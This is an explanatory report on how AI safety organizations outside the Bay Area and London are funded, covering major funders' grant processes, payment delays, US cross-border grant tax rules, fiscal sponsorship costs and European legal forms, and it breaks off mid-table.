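# How AI safety organizations outside the Bay Area and London are funded

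## What these organizations are and what they have to pay for

AI safety organizations try to reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do. Many focus on catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, and leave harms such as bias or surveillance to other groups. Few have much to sell, so they depend on grants, donations and some government money. A small number of funders, the largest of them American, supply most of this funding.

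Most of these organizations and grantmakers work in the field's two hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area and London. A non-hub group is an organization whose staff work mainly elsewhere. The term includes a team in Boston as well as one in Bengaluru, but groups outside the United States and Britain have more complicated finances because much of their money has to cross a border.

### The work and the people who do it

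Technical researchers study how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. Testers examine finished models to find out what they can do and how they behave under pressure. Policy staff draft rules, argue for them in public and brief officials. Training programs bring in new people. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to enter the field, points newcomers to MATS and SPAR and describes both programs as pairing them with mentors for a first research project.

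Together, these organizations employ fewer people than a mid-sized hospital. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. More than half of the 70 technical entries had five people or fewer. These figures are rough because the analyst found organizations with an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. One group also appears twice, and a commenter pointed out that many academics do safety research without calling it that. A contractor who tried to list every organization in spring 2026 had similar problems. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes people with senior posts at several organizations, charities that spend perhaps a fifth of their effort on AI, and websites with nobody active behind them.

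### Why the Bay Area and London are hubs

Site Selection's *Bay Area Bonanza* sorted the 500 most highly valued AI firms by city and found 70 in San Francisco and 21 in Palo Alto. Mountain View, San Jose and Santa Clara bring the Bay Area total to at least 122, compared with 44 in New York and 19 in London. New York is not a comparable center of safety work despite having more of these firms than London, so the location of company headquarters cannot fully explain where safety work is concentrated.

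London's importance in AI safety comes from a few institutions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and funds research, had about 75 staff in the 2025 count, more than any other organization on the list. Google DeepMind is also in London. GovAI, an AI policy research center, opened an office there in 2025 and tried out co-working space and networking events. Alumni of its programs went on to both DeepMind and the institute. Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (2026) credits this growing ecosystem with increasing British influence.

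In 2024, even the UK institute, which had just over 30 staff in London, planned a San Francisco office to be closer to Anthropic, OpenAI and local engineers, according to Longterm Wiki. In the LessWrong post *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*, the founder keesbrinkmans (2026) described getting a grant and deciding to launch a program for people who wanted to found AI safety organizations. It would start a week later in San Francisco, "on the other side of the world".

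Founders have a financial reason to be near grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes them not only reading applications but also looking for promising work themselves and helping to start new projects. (80,000 Hours, a careers charity, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder.) A founder who shares an office building with a grantmaker presumably has an advantage over a founder in Cape Town, though neither account gives a measure of it.

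### Five kinds of non-hub group

**A university team** has a host that can supply a building, a payroll office and a legal identity. Maksym Andriushchenko's AI Safety and Alignment group at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, is close to this type. It studies AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and has links with a Max Planck institute and the Tübingen AI Center. Some university teams still take their grants through a fiscal sponsor, a separate charity that receives and administers money for a project with no charitable status of its own. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an American-run funder, awarded $58,000 to a Prague team, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of ACS* lists a Czech association, Epistea, as the receiving charity.

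**An independent research nonprofit** has to set up and pay for its own administration. LawZero in Montreal, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is building "Scientist AI", which Bengio intends as a check on other models. LawZero grew out of Mila, a Montreal research institute, and was still working on the second floor of Mila's headquarters when The Logic reported on it in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Its finances are far from typical, because few founders can raise money on a reputation like Bengio's. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported initial donations of US$30 million, a plan for more than 200 staff and a letter of intent from the Canadian government.

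**A policy group** needs people near the officials it hopes to persuade, so it may have to pay for an office in an expensive diplomatic city. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which had about ten staff in the 2025 count, works in Geneva, close to the United Nations bodies whose AI discussions it follows.

**A training program** can cost very little if people volunteer their time. ENAIS, a European network of AI safety groups, runs AI Safety Collab, an online course with an orientation week and four weeks of discussion in groups of five to ten. According to *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, the central team handles applications, scheduling and facilitator training, while local groups recruit participants and may hold meetups. In reply to a question in the comments on that announcement, ENAIS said it could not afford to pay facilitators.

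**A volunteer-run local group** may have no payroll. AI Safety Poland's organizers are unpaid, including an executive director who took on the role half-time for six months in 2026. The group's Slack workspace had 120 monthly users that spring, according to *AI Safety Poland Updates*. Most of its costs are for meetups, and the volunteers pay whatever grants and partners do not cover. AI Safety Berlin started the same way. In its launch notice, included in *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard* (2025), the organizers said they had no funding and were not yet looking for any.

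### The five sources of money

**Large philanthropic grants** run from around a hundred thousand dollars to tens of millions. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) to Redwood Research, a Bay Area nonprofit. The same funder gave $1 million to Andriushchenko's group in Tübingen, according to ELLIS Institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026). Some of this money comes through a request for proposals (RFP), a public call that names the subjects a funder wants to pay for. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for work on countries other than the US and China, offered about $10 million, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. The first application was meant to take under an hour, with a final decision within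 eight weeks. Coefficient Giving makes its awards conditional on legal checks before payment.

**Regrants** are usually smaller and faster. In regranting, a funder gives money to another person or organization, who decides which projects receive it. *Funding*, a directory of AI safety funders, lists Manifund, a platform where individual regrantors each have a pool of money for publicly posted projects. *Reach the university that trained close to 20% of OpenAI early employees* is a typical Manifund request, for one semester of work with students in Warsaw. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also gives small grants, approved $4,800 in under two hours to cover most of AI Safety Poland's local costs for five events. Grants this small can be approved quickly because little is at stake, but they aren't enough to hire staff.

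**Public research grants** pay for a described piece of research, often for years at a time. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is open to applicants worldwide. The ELLIS Institute (2026) reported that three Tübingen researchers won a grant from it that pays five people to work full time for two years, studying whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them. The UK institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the program received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which 101 reached a second stage and 60 won funding, or fewer than one in thirteen. Only part of the £27 million available was public money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders were also partners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions smaller public grants in the UK, which give up to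 £200,000 in seed funding to projects to protect society from AI's effects.

Under a **government contract**, a public body pays a supplier to deliver a specified service, such as a set of model tests or a technical study. It usually chooses the supplier through a tender, a public competition that it may divide into separately awarded lots. A contract can be large, but the buyer sets the task and the deadline and often pays after delivery, so the supplier needs cash to start. The paperwork can also be heavy for a small nonprofit. When the European Union put AI safety work out to tender, a service called Tendery.ai offered applicants free help, according to *Funding*. The number of possible buyers has grown because governments from Kenya to Singapore now have national AI safety institutes, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes.

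**Donations** from individuals tend to be the smallest source of funding and the one with the fewest restrictions. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, is a registered foundation in the Netherlands. In December 2025 it set out to raise €21,000, enough to pay ten volunteers €175 a month through 2026. It argued that the stipend would let someone who could spare a few hours at weekends lead a local chapter. Organizations have to repeat this kind of fundraising every year. Gates (2026) argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups were badly underfunded and needed money within weeks rather than months. Gates had founded one such group, and the organizations wrote most of the summaries in the article.

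### Costs, and what a grant will pay for

Salaries are the largest cost for most groups with employees. According to its *About us* page, the nonprofit behind the *Funding* directory runs on about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which covers one full-time and one part-time salary and some extras such as web hosting. Campaign groups have more small expenses, and PauseAI's include venues, catering, travel, software and a notary. Technical groups must also buy computing time. Some funders offer help in kind. For example, Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* invites applications for grants, office space and computing at sites in San Francisco and Berlin.

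A grant is either core funding, which an organization may spend on anything within its mission, including rent and administration, or a project grant, which it may spend only on a described piece of work. An organization can receive both from the same funder, as Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has from Coefficient Giving. Its *Our funding* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient in October 2026 and a separate $2.74 million in March for a public tracker of data centers. Epoch AI could not simply move the tracker money to a more urgent need. Core funding can also be irregular. The previous large general grant from Coefficient on the list, for $8.5 million, was dated April 2025, a year and a half earlier.

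Project grants cover only part of an organization's indirect costs, which are rent, administration and other shared costs. The amount is often a fixed percentage of the project's direct costs.

A hypothetical nonprofit in the euro area has four staff and spends €300,000 a year. Of that, €240,000 goes to pay, including mandatory employer contributions, and €60,000 goes to everything else. The group has €150,000 in the bank.

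| The invented group | Amount |
|---|---|
| Staff | 4 |
| Pay, including employer contributions | €240,000 a year |
| Everything else | €60,000 a year |
| Total costs | €300,000 a year, or €25,000 a month |
| Money in the bank | €150,000 |
| Runway with no income | 6 months |

If project grants pay for all four staff and add 10% for indirect costs, a rate chosen only for illustration, the group receives €264,000. If the other €60,000 is all shared costs, the grants leave €36,000 uncovered every year, even though every salary is funded. Core funding or donations have to fill the gap. A volunteer group without an office hardly has this problem, and a university team's host can sometimes cover the shared costs.

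Runway is the number of months an organization can keep operating on the money it holds. The invented group spends €25,000 a month, so with no income its €150,000 lasts six months, provided it can spend the money on anything. If a donor had given €50,000 of it for a summer school, the remaining €100,000 would cover only four months of ordinary costs.

Six months is long enough to get a decision from a funder that answers in eight weeks and, if necessary, apply to another. It would not have been long enough for the first round of the Alignment Project, which opened in July 2025. The Tübingen researchers announced their award in February 2026.

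## How American philanthropy funds groups abroad, and how much

Coefficient Giving, the American funder that made the grants to Redwood Research and the Tübingen group, expects to supply more than half of what AI safety's main philanthropic funders plan to give in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on November 1, estimates past and planned giving for thirteen funders. The estimates count only AI safety giving, and many are best guesses based on public statements.

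| Funder | What it is | Base | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker and adviser to donors | San Francisco | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | San Francisco (all advertised jobs) | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors | – | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Nonprofit funder and investor | Switzerland | $30M | $100M |
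| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund | UK and Sweden | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for a few wealthy donors | Remote, with team weeks in the Bay Area | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Pooled grant rounds, announced in July 2026 | – | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | – | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | – | $10M | $20M |
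| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that makes small grants | San Francisco, since 2026 | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Grant program of a German foundation | Berlin | no figure | $10M |
| Manifund | Open funding platform | – | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | – | $1.2M | $4M |
| **Sum of the rows** | | | **$566M** | **$1,852M** |

Civic Tech Field Guide's *Coefficient Giving* (2025) lists San Francisco as Coefficient's base. The other locations come from Manifund, and a dash means Manifund lists no location for that funder.

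### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The 2025 share depends slightly on what counts as AI safety. Manifund combined two of Coefficient's public grant lists, $324.3 million from a fund for AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Counting only the AI fund, Coefficient's share would be 67%. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a figure in between, $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building, more than double the $168 million of 2024.

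Coefficient's lower share for 2026 depends mostly on other funders' plans. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate. In June the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of recipients. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview later took down. If the foundation gave only $130 million and Longview repeated its 2025 total of $60 million, Coefficient's share would be 63%. Coefficient's forecast looks more reliable, since Coefficient reported committing $352 million in August 2026 alone.

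Some money appears in more than one row. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot may be passing some of it on in grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $2.77 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and the old Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. Removing these sums, and all of BlueDot's grants, would reduce the 2026 total by less than 1%.

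Several funders also share the same donors. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and has pledged about $5 million to the first Lightcone round. A group with grants from all three funders may therefore depend on one household more than its list of funders suggests. Other donors provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient directed to all causes in 2025.

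In advice to other donors, Coefficient Giving described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and said that others could correct its blind spots. It also said that many of its top grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any single source. For those groups, a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. This favors groups that can find a second donor, which is harder in a city with no donors. The three funders that Manifund places in Europe (Macroscopic, Astralis and GTR) together expect to give $210 million in 2026, or 11% of the total.

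### How a large grant is made

Coefficient Giving's staff find most of its grantees themselves. According to its *Grantmaking Process*, a typical grant begins when the staff member responsible for it, called the investigator, identifies a promising person or organization and arranges a conversation. If interested, the investigator writes a short note for senior colleagues, and if they agree, an investigation follows. This usually lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. It covers the planned work, the problems the applicant expects and what the applicant would do with grants of different sizes. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months.

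The investigator then makes a fuller case to senior staff, who often decide within a week or two. Their approval is conditional because Coefficient generally does not pay grants directly. It recommends each one to a body such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does its own legal checks and pays the grant. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone through. A renewal requires another investigation, which can be quicker.

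This procedure has become faster. In September 2026 Coefficient said that a typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute.

Muehlhauser (2026), who leads Coefficient's AI governance and policy team, describes three ways its grants begin in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Some begin with a proposal, which may or may not respond to a request for proposals (RFP). Others are renewals, with special attention to the grantees that could grow most. For the rest, Coefficient decides that an organization should exist, looks for a founder and helps that person start it. Muehlhauser's team has moved toward this last approach because it saw many gaps for which it had received no good applications. Looking for founders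 takes far more staff time per dollar granted than responding to applications, and the team closed an RFP to make time for it.

A request for proposals matters most to groups that nobody at Coefficient Giving has met. Coefficient's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, due January 25, 2026, was open to applicants anywhere. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, which was meant to take under an hour, and could usually expect a reply within three weeks. Grants typically ran from $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and could pay for an organization's general costs as well as projects. Coefficient warned that charities outside the United States might face extra checks and that most applicants would get little feedback.

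Other ways to apply for funding remained open in November. Coefficient Giving accepts applications at any time for its *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*, which cover training programs, events, local groups and similar work, and it promises most decisions within three months. In September it also launched Project Tailwind, which invites founders to propose new organizations in categories ranging from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

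Most of the other large funders are harder to approach. Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, Macroscopic does not answer most of them, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI safety work. Longview occasionally publishes requests for proposals but had none open on November 1. The six funders that Manifund marks as taking general applications expect to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. The six do not include Coefficient, whose calls are limited to particular kinds of work. Outside Coefficient, a founder without contacts can apply directly for only a small part of the money.

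### Payment and overheads

Foreign groups wait longer than American ones for their money after approval. Coefficient has published the median time that different kinds of grantees waited for payment in 2024.

| Grantee | US | International |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits other than universities | 22 days | 40 days |
| Universities | 50 days | 76 days |

The extra time goes mainly to legal checks. Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that staff usually only need to confirm an American charity's status in a tax database. A foreign nonprofit has to send founding documents and go through one of two compliance procedures, which commonly take 45 to 90 days. Staff also check its leaders and board members against American sanctions lists. Coefficient will help translate documents and prefers to pay in the local currency.

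An ordinary grant to a nonprofit abroad therefore takes roughly two and a half to five months from the start of the investigation to payment. The group must usually cover its own costs in the meantime, because a grant covers only expenses incurred after its official start date, which by default is the day the last party signs. The invented nonprofit with enough money for six months could wait that long, but if it were refused late in the process, it would have little time to find another funder.

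Coefficient also limits what its grants pay toward indirect costs. Universities can add up to 10% to a project's direct costs, and other organizations can typically add up to 15%. At 15%, the invented group would receive €276,000 if Coefficient paid for all four staff through project grants, and would still have to find €24,000 a year for rent and administration.

### How much leaves the United States and Britain

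There appears to be no published count of AI safety grants by country. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* sorted grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) by type of research, but not by place. A commenter pointed out that the analysis also left out a separate program, through which the funder paid for a lot of work to build up the technical field. A count limited to technical research would miss many of the local groups and courses that make up the field in smaller countries.

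Open Philanthropy recommended $2 million over two years for safety research at Mila, the Montreal institute from which LawZero later grew. It also recommended two grants totaling $580,236 over two years to Good Ancestors, which campaigns in Australia for policies to reduce catastrophic risks. With the $1 million for Andriushchenko's group in Tübingen, these known grants total about $3.6 million.

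| Recipient | Main place of work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Mila | Montreal | $2,000,000 over two years |
| Andriushchenko's group | Tübingen | $1,000,000 |
| Good Ancestors | Australia | $580,236 over two years |
| Redwood Research, for comparison | San Francisco Bay Area | more than $70,000,000 over two years |

The three grants are examples from different years, and there may be larger ones, so their sum does not estimate the total. But they are small by Coefficient's current standards. Its 232 listed grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, and the 88 listed for 2026 by the fall averaged $3.3 million. Most of the grants above $20 million from its catastrophic-risk division date from 2026. Redwood's grant is almost twenty times as large as the three foreign grants combined.

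Coefficient's public database could be counted in full, but for 2026 the count would leave out most of the money. The database showed $287 million for the year across the two funds that Manifund uses. It did not include Redwood's new grant, the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute or the $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. Those three grants come to at least $240 million. The total for groups outside the hubs would also depend heavily on where each organization's staff work. If Tsimerman's institute were outside the hubs, its grant would add nearly three times as much as the Montreal, Tübingen and Australian grants combined. Entries also change after publication. Over two weeks in September, the 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million.

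Even a complete list of grants would show only who received the money first. Coefficient's grant to BlueDot would count as money for an organization in San Francisco, or in Britain if the list used an older address. But some of BlueDot's own small grants go abroad, including one to AI Safety Poland. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, whose backers include Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. One of the project's grants went to researchers in Tübingen, Germany. Any American philanthropic money that reached them would appear in the donor's accounts as support for a British program.

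Fiscal sponsors cause the opposite problem. When a project abroad receives its grant through an American charity, the database may list the charity, which has an American address. Remote teams have no single correct location to list. Astralis, for example, has legal entities in Britain and Sweden, but it also has staff in the United States and grantees in Geneva and Singapore.

For these reasons, a count by legal address probably understates what groups abroad receive, though unpublished grants could bias it in either direction. A count by country also differs from a count by hub, because a grant to a policy group in Washington stays in the United States but leaves the Bay Area. A useful count would need to show where each final recipient works, which funders would have to learn from the organizations that pass their money on.

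### Why large grants may stay near the hubs

Some funds exclude most foreign groups. The Mercor AI Safety Fund, a $5 million corporate program announced in September 2026, accepts applicants only from the United States and Britain. Such restrictions are unusual among the larger funders. Coefficient's governance call was open to applicants worldwide, and GTR has no geographic focus.

There may be fewer good applicants elsewhere. Muehlhauser's remark about missing applications fits this, but he was describing gaps in the whole field, not in any particular country. Open calls do attract many applicants. The Alignment Project's came from 42 countries, and Manifund reports that a $1 million round run by its grantmaking.ai project received 581 applications and funded 33. Neither set of figures compares success rates by country. If groups abroad applied often but were rejected more than others,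 the reason might be quality or fit, but if they rarely applied, it would be worth examining whether funders reach them.

The evidence that grantmakers' networks matter is better, because the funder has described its own method. Open Philanthropy said in an older statement that it expected to find most opportunities through "proactive searching and networking" and to fund very few unsolicited proposals. The current emphasis on finding founders may increase this reliance on networks. Coefficient thinks that many people, especially staff at the leading AI companies, could do more good by starting their own projects, and many of those staff work in the hubs.

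Hiring may narrow the networks further. In a 2026 recruitment notice, *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, Coefficient Giving preferred candidates in the Bay Area for the team that plans for the rapid arrival of very powerful AI. The policy team accepted remote staff but said that being near Washington or San Francisco could help, and the capacity-building team had no strong preference. When Muehlhauser named four colleagues who had joined with little experience, a commenter replied that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford, though four people on one team are weak evidence about a whole organization. Coefficient's grants in Montreal, Tübingen and Australia show that its contacts extend beyond the hubs.

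The focus on American policy is another likely reason. The same recruitment notice advertised for grantmakers to work only on US policy, preferably in Washington, and listed experience of US policy as particularly valuable on the wider team. The only specialist post for another country was for China. Coefficient Giving has since appointed Caleb Watney, who is building a separate team, to lead its US policy work. This focus is reasonable for a funder that expects American decisions to have the most influence on the companies building advanced AI, but it leaves less staff time for Brussels or New Delhi.

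The policy team directed over $140 million in 2025, about a third of the $409 million that Manifund attributes to Coefficient. Some of the team's portfolio is international, but Coefficient does not publish the split between American and international work. Even if all the money had gone to American policy, that would not explain why technical research and training are concentrated in the same few places.

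The legal requirements for paying a foreign charity seem too light to explain much of the pattern. The median delay in 2024 was 18 days longer for a foreign nonprofit than for an American one, and 26 days longer for a foreign university. Those figures cover only groups that Coefficient had already decided to fund, so they cannot show whether the prospect of extra paperwork discouraged investigators or applicants earlier.

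Paperwork matters more when the grant is small and staff are scarce. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main thing keeping it from having more impact, and Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. Reaching $30 million would take three grants of $10 million or sixty of $500,000, each with its own investigation. A new group in Cape Town that needs $200,000 and an extra legal check would take far more of an investigator's time per dollar than a Bay Area laboratory that needs $20 million. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its program of career grants to BlueDot, which is set up to make small awards quickly.

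## Legal forms, fiscal sponsors and tax rules for cross-border grants

Suppose a US private foundation agrees to give the invented euro-area nonprofit €300,000, enough to cover one year's costs. A private foundation is a charity that typically gets its money from one family or company. US tax law restricts it more tightly than a public charity, which has many donors or is a certain kind of institution, such as a university or hospital. Because the nonprofit is foreign, the foundation must do more before paying it than it would before paying an American charity.

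The foundation can make an equivalency determination, a finding that the group is equivalent to a US public charity, and then treat the grant almost like a domestic one. Otherwise it must exercise expenditure responsibility, which means checking the group beforehand, restricting how it uses the money, and reporting on the spending to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Nonprofit Law Blog's *International Grantmaking* describes these as the foundation's two options. If it did neither, it would owe a tax of 20% of the grant, or €60,000 here, and a further 100% if it failed to correct the mistake.

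### Equivalency determination

The foundation usually hires a specialist such as NGOsource, which sends the foreign group an online questionnaire. NGOsource's *Welcome to ED* (2023) tells groups to expect a call from a regional partner who can help in their own language and time zone. The group supplies its founding documents, a description of its activities and several years of accounts. It must also show that nobody profits privately from its work, that its assets would go to charity if it closed, and that lobbying is at most a small part of what it does.

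A tax professional then writes an opinion that the foundation can rely on. Before 2015, a foundation could often rely on a sworn statement from the group instead. *International Joint Ventures*, a textbook chapter, explains that such a statement is ordinarily no longer enough under rules published in September 2015. The same rules allow accountants and IRS-licensed tax agents to write these opinions, in addition to attorneys. *Tax Considerations of International Grantmaking in Today's World* (2013), a set of slides on the draft rules by the law firm Venable, predicted that this change would lower costs and let foundations share a common store of determinations. NGOsource now maintains such a store.

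The foreign group's accounts can cause more trouble than the translation. A foundation needs them to show that the group is not the equivalent of a private foundation, according to ICNL, a center for nonprofit law. To pass the usual test, the group must have received at least a third of its support over five years from the public, with each private donor's gifts counting as public support only up to 2% of the total.

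A group with one large funder can easily fail the test. Over five years the invented nonprofit raises €1.5 million. If one private foundation gives €1,350,000 and many small donors give €150,000, only €30,000 of the foundation's money counts. Public support is then €180,000, or 12%. Groups between 10% and a third can still qualify on other evidence that they serve the public, but this is harder. If a public charity had supplied €450,000 of the foundation's share, that sum would normally count in full and public support would rise to 42%. A group less than five years old can rely on the support it reasonably expects, and a university does not have to pass the test. The test gives independent groups a legal reason, as well as a financial one, to look for a second funder.

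Kwong's *International Grantmaking* puts the cost of a determination at $5,000 to $10,000, though the slides are undated and current prices may differ. That is about 2% to 3% of a $300,000 grant, but a quarter to a half of a $20,000 one. A later funder's request is typically cheaper and simpler if a determination is already on file. The European Leadership Network, a foreign policy group that NGOsource has assessed, displays a badge showing that it has one on file. The badge has no legal force, because each determination covers a particular funder and period.

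NGOsource aims to finish a determination in four to six weeks. After requests surged in 2020, it told funders to expect 12 to 14 weeks for a new determination and 10 to 12 for a renewal. If the funder had already spent three months investigating, a delay that long would use up the hypothetical group's six months of money before the grant arrived.

### Expenditure responsibility

The US Treasury's *Reg. 53.4945-5 Grants to Organizations* makes expenditure responsibility the default when a foundation funds a group that is neither a public charity nor in one of a few similar classes. The foundation first looks into the group's management, history and ability to use the money properly. The two then sign an agreement that describes the purpose of the grant and commits the group to repay anything it spends on something else. The group keeps the grant money in a separate account and reports on its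 spending at least once a year, and the foundation includes this information in its own annual return to the IRS.

According to the IRS's *Grants by private foundations*, the foreign group must accept the same limits on the use of the grant as an American private foundation would. These limits matter most to policy groups. The invented nonprofit could use the money to publish an analysis of a draft AI law, but not to press legislators to vote for it. With an equivalency determination, however, the foundation can give core funding to a group that does some lobbying, provided it does not earmark the grant for that purpose.

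| | Equivalency determination | Expenditure responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| What the group supplies | Founding documents, several years of accounts, detailed questionnaire, mostly in English | Answers to an inquiry, signed agreement, later reports |
| Main cost | $5,000–$10,000 in Kwong's estimate, less if one is on file | Staff time on both sides until the money is spent |
| Time before payment | 4–6 weeks as a target, 12–14 during NGOsource's backlog | No standard time; often the choice for urgent grants |
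| Separate account | No | Yes |
| Lobbying | Possible from core funding, within limits | Not with the grant |

Foundations often choose expenditure responsibility because it requires less at the start. The Council on Foundations' *Equivalency Determination or Expenditure Responsibility* lists this as the method's main advantage. The main drawback it lists is that the foundation must collect reports until all the money is spent. Venable recommended expenditure responsibility for one-time or urgent grants, and for groups with poor records or documents that are hard to translate. By that reasoning, a new AI safety group would probably start with expenditure responsibility and seek an equivalency determination once it had regular American funders.

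### Companies and donor-advised funds

Some wealthy donors give through a limited liability company, an ordinary business entity rather than a charity. They get no tax deduction for putting money into it, so the private foundation rules do not apply. The company can pay a foreign group, an individual or a lobbying campaign without using either procedure, though it must still obey sanctions law. However, American donors generally get no income tax deduction for direct gifts to foreign organizations.

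A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gets a tax deduction when paying money in and later recommends grants, but the charity owns the money and makes the final decision. If the charity makes a grant from the account to a foreign organization, the charity itself owes a 20% tax unless the recipient counts as equivalent to a US public charity or the charity exercises expenditure responsibility. It cannot pay an individual from the account. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large provider of these accounts, pays some of the grants that Coefficient recommends, so a foreign group may face much the same paperwork whether that foundation or Good Ventures sends the money.

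A public charity making a foreign grant from its general funds must make sure that the recipient uses the money for charitable purposes, but it does not have to follow the formal steps of expenditure responsibility. According to a legal note from the MacArthur Foundation (2007), a large American grantmaker, a private foundation can avoid those steps by granting to a US public charity first. The charity must then make its own decision about where the money goes. If the foundation has already chosen the final recipient and the charity merely forwards the payment, the IRS can treat the grant as if the foundation had made it directly.

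### Fiscal sponsorship

Many small AI safety projects use a US public charity as their fiscal sponsor. In the fullest version, the project becomes part of the sponsor. *How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship*, a guide for charity founders, explains that the sponsor then has ultimate control over the project's money and debts. The sponsor also hires the staff and sponsors any work visas.

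Ashgro, an American public charity, acts as a fiscal sponsor only for AI safety projects. Ashgro's *We help AI safety projects focus on AI safety* notes that some grantmakers will pay only US public charities. One of its projects, the information site AI Safety Info, credits Ashgro with working out how to pay a team spread around the world. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grant list includes several projects under Ashgro's name. Ashgro typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's total revenue, depending on the project's size, number of employees and complexity.

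*Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* describes a similar service from Convergence, an AI safety research organization. Convergence charges about 7% of what a project spends and accepts only projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, which would rule out a half-time organizer in Warsaw. It holds the grants, pays the team, files the taxes and keeps the books, but the project has to find its own funding.

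Ashgro's and Convergence's rates are not directly comparable because Ashgro charges on revenue and Convergence on spending. At 8% of revenue, the invented group keeps 92 cents of each euro it raises, so it must raise about €326,000 (€300,000 / 0.92) to spend €300,000.

| Fee | Amount to raise | Fee paid |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of revenue | €315,789 | €15,789 |
| 8% of revenue | €326,087 | €26,087 |
| 10% of revenue | €333,333 | €33,333 |
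| 7% of spending | €321,000 | €21,000 |

Some of the €60,000 the group spends on things other than pay goes to bookkeeping, payroll and legal advice, and a sponsor would take over much of that work in return for its fee. If this saved the group €26,000 a year, it would cover an 8% fee. Savings that large are plausible for a new team, but less so for one that already has a good accountant.

Project grants make the fee harder to afford. If Coefficient paid for all four staff, the group would receive €276,000, and an 8% fee would be €22,080. If the fee had to come out of the €36,000 for indirect costs, only €13,920 would remain for rent and all other indirect costs.

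Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) advises projects to compare fiscal sponsors' missions as well as their fees, because some sponsors closely supervise a project's decisions while others leave them to the project. A project that expects to become independent also needs a written agreement on whether it can take its remaining money with it.

European donors usually cannot deduct gifts to an American charity, so an American sponsor is little help in raising money from them. It may also have to comply with foreign employment law when it pays staff abroad. A local sponsor, such as Epistea for the Prague research team, avoids some of these problems.

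### Legal forms in Europe

A group that wants its own legal identity has to choose a national legal form, because the EU has no general one for nonprofits. In most countries, the group first registers and then applies separately for the tax status that lets donors deduct their gifts. The times below are typical but not guaranteed.

| Form | How to set it up | Typical time | Political work | Deduction for local donors |
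|---|---|---|---|---|
| German registered association (e.V.) | Seven founding members; entry in a court register | One to three months, including tax status | Only in support of a recognized charitable purpose | Yes, up to 20% of income |
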